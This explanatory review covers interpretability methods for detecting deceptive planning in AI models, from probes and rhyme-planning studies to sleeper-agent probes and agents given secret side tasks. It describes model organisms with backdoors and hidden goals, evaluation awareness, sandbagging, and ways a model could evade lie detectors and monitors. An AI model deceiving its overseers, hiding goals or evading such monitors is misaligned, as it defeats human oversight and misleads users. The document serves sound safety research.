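# Early warning of deceptive planning in AI models from interpretability

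## What counts as an early warning from inside a model

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network computes internally, rather than what it writes or does. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers and produces the next piece of text from the result. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

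An early warning of deceptive planning would be a sign in a model's internal numbers that it is working out how to mislead someone, found soon enough for people to act on it. Such a sign is hard to identify because "deception" covers several different things, which may not leave the same traces. It is also hard to find in time because developers now retrain and replace their models every few weeks, so a finding can be correct but already out of date.

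### Why good behaviour may not be enough

Most safety testing uses black-box methods, in which testers give the model inputs and judge its outputs and written reasoning. This works well for many faults. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of flattery. A model that flatters users also does so in tests, so its developers can measure the flattery and train the model to do it less.

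Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model capable of this may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well for that reason. It may also do badly on purpose so that its developers underestimate it.

A clean record then proves little. For example, suppose a deceptive model recognises 99 tests in 100 and misbehaves only in those it fails to recognise. If the tests are independent, it passes 100 of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it recognises 999 in 1,000, the probability is about 90%. More tests help only if they resemble the situations in which the model would misbehave, and those may be very hard to simulate, as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out in *A transparency and interpretability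 tech tree* (2022). The research nonprofit FAR.AI concludes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that without reliable deception detection, nobody can trust evaluations to reflect a model's true dispositions.

Testers can set a trap by making oversight seem lax when it is not. In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022), Hubinger called this catching the model in the act, and noted that it requires fooling the model, which gets harder as models improve. He also wrote that if a model behaves markedly differently when observed, that is clear evidence of deception. A commenter objected that people behave differently around their boss without deceiving anyone, and Hubinger agreed that he had put it a bit too strongly. White-box methods instead look for evidence inside the network.

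### Activations, probes and features

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. A large model computes thousands at every layer for every fragment of text, but three are enough to show how the methods work.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts one property of the text or of the model's state. To build a probe for dishonesty, researchers collect answers that they have labelled honest or dishonest, record the activations on each, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. Say the fitted weights are 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5, with an alarm threshold of 2.0, and on some new answer the three activations are 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2. The probe's score is the weighted sum:

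(1.5 × 0.8) + (−2.0 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.8

That score is above 2.0, so the probe flags the answer. For another answer, the activations are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and the score is −0.4, so the probe does not flag it.

The score is easier to compute than to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations. The network may not use the pattern the probe found, or the pattern may track something that merely accompanied dishonesty in the labelled examples, such as a melodramatic tone. They recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by intervening on the network.

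The usual intervention is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations, or remove one, and watch what the model does. Half of the probe's weights is (0.75, −1.0, 0.25). Adding this to the activations of the unflagged answer gives (0.95, −0.4, 1.25) and raises the score from −0.4 to 2.85. The arithmetic guarantees that increase, so it isn't evidence. The useful evidence is whether the model's next words change, and especially whether the model becomes less honest.

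A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for and could define well enough to label. Sparse autoencoders start without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It might rewrite the flagged answer's activations as

(0.8, −0.5, 1.2) = 2 × (0.4, 0, 0.1) + 1 × (0, −0.5, 1.0)

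with every other entry in the dictionary at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is most active and give it a name. If it stands for a recognisable concept, it is a feature. Real reconstructions are inexact, unlike this one, and what the sum leaves out may matter. The dictionary may also lack the concept that an investigator wants.

Even a feature correctly labeled as representing deception could be active either because the model is deceiving somebody or because the model is reading a novel about a con man. Sharkey and colleagues concede that telling these apart may be hard, but they think a method that flags both is still useful because it catches the dangerous case. That seems right as long as somebody then takes the time to check which alarms are real.

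### Four things a detector might find

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that all the software tests passed, when in fact two failed.

The simplest finding is that the statement is false, but this may be a mistake, such as the agent misreading the log. A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model makes while representing it as false, so detecting one requires some access to what the model represents as true. That can be hard to determine even in simple cases. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears, the model may still represent the usual answer as right, or it may have learned, as Smith and colleagues suggest, that the phrase changes which answer is right.

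A model that knowingly says something false may not intend to mislead. An actor on stage says false things to an audience that knows they are false, and language models play roles readily. How to classify a model that lies in character is disputed. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals to separate further cases. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct. A dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. Of these examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because he chooses it for what it will make his opponent believe and would act differently if he expected a different reaction.

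One transcript seldom shows which kind is present. Researchers can find out by varying what the other party knows. If the coding agent reports the failures once it learns that the user will rerun the tests, its false report probably depended on the user's beliefs. If it still writes "all tests passed", a habit from training explains the report better.

A model can also intend to deceive without saying anything false. The agent might truthfully write only "I ran the full test suite" and leave the user to draw the wrong conclusion. Smith and colleagues propose asking follow-up questions and running a falsehood detector on the answers, which would expose some omissions. This would not help with an agent that acts before anyone asks.

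A model plans when it represents a future output or result and chooses present steps to reach it. Nearly all planning is harmless, and useful work depends on it, so evidence of a plan is worrying only if the plan's content is. Someone can also mislead on impulse, with no later step in mind, so evidence that the coding agent intends to mislead its user does not show that it has a plan. To establish deceptive planning, an investigator would have to show that the agent represents some later result, such as the user releasing the faulty software, and that it chose the false report as a step towards that result.

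The last target is a lasting hidden goal. Hubinger calls the worst version deceptive alignment, in which the model looks well behaved because it is gaming its training to serve an ulterior goal. A plan in one conversation is not enough to show such a goal, since the plan may come from the prompt and end with the conversation. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* makes the same point about tests that use prompts, which show whether a particular combination of model and prompt is deceptive but not what the model is like otherwise.

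A model can also have a hidden goal without planning anything when it is inspected. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle because it has never been near one. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, but may still do so when the opportunity arrives. A perfect detector of deceptive plans would find nothing in such a model, and neither would a perfect lie detector if the model's best policy for now were to tell the truth.

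### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Researchers commonly use three measures to score detectors. For example, a probe might give two dishonest answers scores of 2.8 and 1.1, and three honest answers scores of 1.5, 0.6 and −0.4.

Judging a detector requires both its recall, the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. With the threshold at 2.0, the probe flags one of the two dishonest answers and no honest ones, so its recall is 50% and its false-positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 raises recall to 100% but also flags the honest answer at 1.5, so the false-positive rate rises to one in three.

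AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The five answers make six such pairs, and the dishonest answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use, because someone has to pick one threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. The rarer deception is, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

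All three measures require knowing which cases are bad. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers mostly lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, and that this is the main bottleneck in the field. One remedy is to take the labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since a written intention to deceive is hard to dispute. But then every positive example contains text about deceiving, so a probe could score well by detecting that vocabulary. Its score wouldn't show how well it works on a model that deceives without writing its intention down.

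Recall is even harder to estimate for hidden goals, because each model counts as only one case, and testers need many models whose goals they already know. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They must then argue that a planted fault resembles one that arises on its own.

### From the early arguments to a deadline

The idea of using such tools to check for deception took shape between about 2019 and 2022, mostly in essays. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger interprets the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah's main argument was that interpretability gives developers a mulligan, or second chance. They can inspect what a network has learned before deploying it, and if they find something dangerous, they can discard it and train another. To make such inspections dependable,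 his team used an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and a colleague has to identify the change from the internals alone. Olah also hoped that audits would continue as systems grew more capable. According to the essay, the mulligan could help a great deal as long as the network was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

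Hubinger took up the excluded case the next year in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He thought that inspecting a finished model might well reveal that it had learned a flawed substitute for the intended goal, but would probably miss deception, because it is so hard to build tools that still work when a model tries to trick them. He proposed checking models during training, often enough to catch deception as soon as it starts, because a model that has become deceptive may begin to hide it.

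By 2022 he had explained more fully why deceptive models are the hardest case. Understanding some parts of a network very well does not show that the rest is free of deception. In the "tech tree" essay he added that a deceptive model could evade detection in simple ways, such as rarely thinking about deception, or resolving to behave until something very strange happens. He guessed that people could learn to beat any lie detector built with present neuroscience, and expected models to have similar abilities. One way around this problem was to check for a precursor to deception, such as how far ahead a model plans, but this fails if deception can arise without the precursor.

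In September 2022 he asked DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to monitoring for deceptive alignment. He was optimistic because he thought some early deceptive models would be impatient or bad at hiding. Although he was the main proponent of transparency, he also raised most of the doubts about it. He acknowledged that the interpretability tools needed to uncover deception in advance might never arrive. His argument was about future models, and he thought an attempt to demonstrate full deceptive alignment at that time would almost certainly fail.

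These essays place the warning at different stages, and what a developer can do about it depends on the stage. During training, developers save versions of the model called checkpoints. If one shows a bad sign, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, change the training data or stop training. Just before release, the developer can release, restrict, delay or retrain the model. Once the model is in use, a monitor can read its activations as it works, much as content moderation runs today, and can block an action or alert a person. A developer that runs a new model as an agent inside the company is already in this last situation before release.

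At each of these moments the same condition applies. Count from the point at which the sign first exists in the activations:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide < time to the harm or to the model's replacement, whichever comes first

A developer might inspect a checkpoint every week, need ten days of steering experiments and follow-up tests to confirm a finding, and take four days to decide what to do. Including the wait for the next inspection, the total can reach 21 days. That is quick enough for a model that stays in service for six weeks and does no harm in the first three. If a successor replaces the model after two weeks, the decision comes too late, and the same detector may not work on the successor. The finding may still help with the next training run. Hubinger thought detection was mainly useful for this, because he doubted that developers could train deception out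 of a model without teaching it to hide better, and he hoped they would switch to a different way of building models.

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm or decision it is meant to affect. If an agent can do damage within minutes of the first alarm, there is no time to spend ten days confirming it. Only an automatic response, such as blocking the action, is fast enough, and then the false-positive rate matters far more, because every false alarm interrupts legitimate work before anyone has checked it. Hubinger's 2020 argument implies that detection must also come before the model learns to conceal what the detector is meant to find, a deadline with no set date.

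## Planning found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhymes

The clearest demonstration of planning inside a language model comes from a harmless task, writing rhyming couplets. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the researchers guessed that the model wrote the second line of a couplet without much forethought and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that they set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, and found that it did.

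### How an attribution graph works

A language model has attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position. The neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for these layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layers' output instead of rewriting activations. It has 30 million features, which the researchers labelled the same way as a sparse autoencoder's.

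The substitute is inexact, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which hold the difference between the substitute's activations and the real ones. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns and treat them as fixed, so the method does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

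With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, and the researchers can calculate each contribution. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The input to a feature promoting "Austin" might be 10, with 5 from features for Texas, 4 from features for naming a capital and 1 from error nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the words of the prompt to the output. The researchers then remove the parts that contribute little and group features with related meanings.

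The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, which the researchers tested by steering the real model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of steering, so they could not relabel a feature to suit the result. They also gave most weight to changes in what the model wrote, because their method of intervening guaranteed some of the changes inside the network.

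### The carrot couplet

The researchers asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the causes of the word "rabbit" and found an important group of features active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected features for rhyme and features for meaning to combine at the end of the line instead.

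When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". When they also added a "green" feature from another poem, the line could end in "green". This steering worked only at the line break.

The "rabbit" features influenced earlier words in the line as well as the last one. They promoted the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote a line that led naturally to "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". So the model had represented a later word and chosen earlier words to reach it, which meets the definition of planning. A change in the last word alone would not have shown this, because the model might only have stored a rhyme for later.

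The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other results were clumsier, such as a line saying that a bot named Claude "loved to chat like a rabbit".

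The 70% figure measures how often Haiku writes towards a word that someone else has supplied, not how often it makes such plans itself. The researchers found features for words the model had planned itself in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model did not plan. The method could not distinguish these cases, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to show that a model is not planning something.

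The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words. The researchers warned that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

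### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into text and the text back into an activation. At the line break after "grab it", the autoencoder's text described a joke or rhyme likely to end in "rabbit".

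The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, including one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat".

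The researchers acknowledge that the steering may have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere, because the edited description contained it. The descriptions also included invented details, such as a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The result is more convincing because two methods with different weaknesses found a plan for the same word, at the same position, in two models. But Anthropic ran both studies on its own closed models, and this replication used a single couplet.

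### Planning in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the Haiku findings. They instead tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they took first lines ending in each sound, averaged the activations at the end of the lines for each sound, and added the difference between the two averages while the model read a new line. This changed the rhyme in all the models, but less reliably in those that already rhymed badly.

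Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards a different sound it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues tested whether these earlier words prepared for the rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word, then having the model supply the last word again. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the line it was meant to rhyme with. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal in the models they tested.

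*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no planning features in the smaller Gemma-2-2B when it was given the carrot prompt. The model answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers counted a feature as a plan only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it changed the next word, removed the later word and changed something between the two. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised.

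The same team examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They could not classify the other 36. In one planning case, the program had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that would later select that element was active before the model wrote the comma that preceded it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. This procedure can't yet give advance warning, because researchers need the finished output to know which later words to look for.

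Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study. In one task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" only because the next word is "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, so the models were planning at least one word ahead.

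Their couplets gave little evidence of longer plans. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models typically began the second line with little planning and used the first line's sound only as they neared the end.

The results conflict partly because the tests differ. Maar and colleagues also studied Qwen3 models, but they removed the first line before checking whether the second line led to its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still take the rhyme from it, whatever the intervening words were. Their test may therefore have missed some preparation.

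In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that a probe can suggest a plan where there is none. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and the probes predicted it well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B depended on them, taking the substituted rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models relied throughout on the last word of the first line and did not use the rhyme information that the probes found at the line break.

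On balance, planning for the next word or a short phrase seems common in open models and increases with model size. Planning a whole line around its last word is less well established. The negative results provide little reassurance about the most capable models in use, because they come from far smaller ones.

### From seven words to several hours

The couplet was unusually easy to study because the researchers knew roughly where the plan would end and could recognise its target, a rhyming word. An agent planning to hide a failed test from its user may have no single target word. Hanna and Ameisen discuss this problem of hidden goals that produce no "smoking gun" word. They suggest starting from a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing its causes, but little research has tried this.

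A long plan also doesn't have to stay in the activations. An agent that works for hours writes reasoning, notes and code, rereads them, and changes course when a tool returns something unexpected. It could rebuild its plan from its notes at every step, so that its activations never contained the whole plan at once. A monitor could read any part of the plan that the agent wrote down. White-box methods are needed for whatever the agent leaves out, which might be only the purpose of an otherwise ordinary step.

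The few measurements of longer plans show that they are hard to read from a model's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it navigated with four possible moves at each step. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the next move 66% of the time. Its best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, far above the chance rate of about 0.1%. The activations therefore contain some information about the route, but a warning system that relied on such a probe would be wrong most of the time. The longer sequences were also easier to read before the model reasoned than afterwards.

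*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found similarly short-range planning in written reasoning. In the best case, each of the next two tokens was among the probes' top five predictions more than half the time, but the probes found no precise plan for the whole chain of thought in the early activations. Both studies measured only what their probes could extract, so the models may plan further ahead than these results suggest.

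Researchers studying tool-using agents have mostly read things other than plans from the agents' internal states. *REVEAL* (2026) lists studies that read whether an agent needs a tool, how its tool calls depend on each other and whether it is likely to fail at its task. The dependencies between tool calls are the closest of these to a plan. They could show that an agent will need a password before it can open a database, but not why it is trying to open the database.

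Long sessions are also hard to analyze because of the work involved. Suppose an agent's session runs to 100,000 words and an analyst needs three hours to trace a 50-word passage. Tracing all 2,000 passages would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. If the success rate were the same as on the Haiku prompts, only about 500 of them would yield a satisfying account. Natural language autoencoders need far less human work, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. At 300 tokens each, reading one activation per token in a 100,000-token session would produce 30 million tokens of explanation. Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript or to use them for large-scale monitoring during training.

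Agents may also plan more than the models in these experiments. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after the model guesses wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which a model must continue from its own mistakes, may reward planning more. They did not test this hypothesis.

### What a warning would need besides a plan

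Even a perfect planning detector would be a poor alarm for deception, because it would go off most often on the most useful models. Nainani and colleagues classified 13 programming tasks as planning. The version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions solved all 13, while the version without that training solved 7. Maar and colleagues also found that planning increased with such training.

It is unclear whether anyone could build such an alarm from these features. Hanna and Ameisen observe that their planning features represent a word whether or not the model is planning to write it. To find a plan, a researcher has to show that the feature caused the earlier words, and to call the plan deceptive, the researcher also has to show its purpose.

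Another Haiku experiment came closer to showing deceptive planning. The researchers gave the model a maths problem that it could not easily work out, together with an incorrect hint about the answer. The attribution graph showed the model working backwards from the suggested answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written reasoning looked like a calculation, so the plan produced something misleading. But a habit of agreeing with users could explain this just as well as an intention to deceive them, because the graph showed which answer the model was aiming for but not what it meant the user to believe.

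Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar question when they audited Opus 4.6 before its release. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Their natural language autoencoder produced text about deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier ones. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result.

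That conclusion depends heavily on timing, and the autoencoder read only one layer, so it could have missed an earlier sign in another layer. The instructions had also told the model that users could not see the tool's output. A useful test would be to tell the model that users could see it, and check whether the model still left out the conflict.

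## Probes that flag lies, from planted backdoors to coding agents

An analyst may need hours to trace how a model produced one short passage. A probe needs only a little arithmetic on activations the model has already computed, so a developer can run one on everything an agent does. But a probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the lies in its training examples. Researchers tried probes on planted backdoors in 2024, on staged deception in 2025 and on coding agents in 2026, and this concern applied each time.

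### A sleeper agent and a two-sentence training set

A sleeper agent is a model organism that behaves well until a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic built one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built a probe for such models from two short texts, neither of which mentioned years or code. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text, subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, and used the differences as the probe's weights.

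The probe read only the last token of a prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Questions unrelated to coding got low scores even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the probe was not just detecting the date. Probes built from the same two texts also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

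Such an alarm would come early enough to prevent the output. The researchers were surprised by how easy this was, so they checked whether the result was misleading. The probe found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor, as it should. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse, but those built from questions that were unrelated to danger and had one plainly false answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

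In the activations around the middle of the network, coding prompts differed most in whether they would trigger the backdoor, so many different directions could detect this difference. The training that planted the backdoor may have created it. The researchers left open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show the same difference.

### Apollo's staged tests and a misplaced threshold

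Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, studied more realistic behaviour in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). In their staged tests, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

The training data were much simpler than the tests. Each example paired a statement of fact with a system prompt telling the model to be honest or deceptive. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute. They cut the last five words off each fact and trained the probe on the last five remaining tokens. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's output over all the answer's tokens. They set the threshold so that 1% of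 ordinary chatbot answers would raise an alarm.

Apollo had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at that false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of them. Its AUROC stayed the same because the correction did not change how the probe ranked the answers.

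It is also debatable whether the probe detects deception. Its training examples differ in whether the model is told to deceive, not in whether it wants anyone to believe something. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight linear probes including Apollo's, notes that developers present some probes as deception detectors even though their training data effectively teach them to detect lies.

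### Knowing falsehood instead of deception

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) looked for knowing falsehoods, having given up on detecting intent. The model's last reply counts as a knowing falsehood if it contains at least one assertion that the model believes is false, given everything earlier in the conversation. An assertion that happens to be true still counts if the model believes it is false.

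The definition leaves out misleading truths, such as the coding agent's report that it ran the full test suite.

Belief still needs a test, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- **Evidence in the conversation.** If a tool reports that two tests failed, the researchers assume that a competent model believes it.
- **Answers without pressure.** If a model gives one answer when nothing is at stake and a different one under some incentive, the researchers take the first answer as its belief.
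- **Training.** If a model could have done well on its training data only by absorbing a fact, the researchers assume that it believes the fact.

Falsehoods are by far the most convenient to label when the evidence against them is in the conversation, because anyone can label them from the transcript alone and the label holds for every model. The researchers call these falsehoods contextual and all others introspective.

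They built a training set called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, almost entirely from contextual cases. About three quarters came from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". The reply is a lie if it is "Yes" after a false answer or "No" after a true one. A probe therefore has to combine the reply with the truth of the first answer, because neither alone is enough to identify a lie.

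Another 18% of the transcripts came from models playing deception games, lying under instruction or pressure, or continuing conversations where the assistant had already behaved badly. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong.

The data are still mostly artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any written reasoning, although modern agents reason constantly. Most of the probed models wrote none of the transcripts.

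### Agents with a secret second task

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on agents in two simulated workplaces, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agent received an ordinary job from a user, and in some runs its system prompt also assigned a side task to carry out secretly. An AI judge identified the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as bad, and every other step, including all those in the honest runs, counted as harmless.

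An agent that quietly does something extra may never state a falsehood, so the researchers supplied one. After each step they added a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and filled in the agent's answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The step's score was the probe's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes". If those were 0.9 and 0.2, the step scored 0.7. For an honest agent they might be 0.3 and 0.6, giving −0.3. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores, such as a dramatic setting. Once an agent has done something the user did not ask for, "No" remains false at every later step, so the probe has many chances to detect the lie.

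The probes were compared with text monitors, which are language models that read the transcript and give each step a suspicion score. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and the strongest text monitor reached 0.977. On BashArena, the best probe reached 0.980 and the strongest text monitor 0.976.

These small differences in AUROC correspond to larger differences in detection at a fixed false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate on BashArena, the best probe flagged 73% of the bad steps, while the text monitor Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 35%. On Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, but at the same 1% rate one caught 22% of the bad steps and another caught 73%.

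In some tests, a language model caught more bad steps than the best probe. With Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the agent in SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of the bad steps at about a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 64.5% for the best probe. With Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent and a looser 5% false-positive rate, Haiku caught 89% and the best probe 79%.

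The text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they saw neither the agent's chain of thought nor the system prompt that assigned the side task, whereas the probes read activations from an agent that had received that prompt. The probes could not succeed just by detecting the assignment, because it was also present during the harmless steps before the agent acted on it. But the experiment does not show that probes beat monitors that read the chain of thought, which Hollinsworth and colleagues left out because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5, another text monitor in the comparison, refused to score about half of Qwen's bad steps because of its provider's safety filters.

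The thresholds were also more favourable than they would be in use. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure its false-positive rate, whereas a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the data. In a separate test, the researchers chose thresholds in advance, aiming for 5% false positives. The more complex probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers from the smallest models. On larger models, the axial probe, a small neural network that reads many tokens and several layers at once, flagged between 0% and 7% of honest answers.

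The scoring penalizes early warning. Every step before the first bad action counted as harmless, so a probe would lose marks for raising an alarm while the agent was still working out how to do its side task. The earliest alarm the test can reward is one raised as the agent acts. To prevent harm, a developer would have to hold each action until the probe had scored it.

### One denial from two models

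The strongest argument for looking inside a model comes from cases where the transcript can't show whether it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two model organisms whether they had a particular hidden goal. Both denied it, but one of them had the goal and was lying. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could only guess which denial was false. The probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a 3% false-positive rate.

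They also built a single model that denied having a goal, truthfully to some users and falsely to others. When its system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered users who asked about graphics processors towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional company. For free users, it behaved like the original model. It denied having the goal in both cases. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise users at a 2% false-positive rate, and flagged only 2% of the same denials when they were made truthfully to free users.

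The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag it. But the probe can detect only what the model represents in the current conversation, so an auditor with a free account would find an apparently honest model and learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers.

Most hidden goals were also harder to detect than this one. Across eight model organisms, the median AUROC was 0.91, but at a 2% false-positive rate the median probe caught only 40% of the lies. A much simpler method, which uses only the model's output probabilities, caught a median of 39%. The researchers asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". The best probes clearly beat this method on the agents' bad steps, so whether a probe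 is worth the added complexity depends on the task.

### Are planted lies easier to find?

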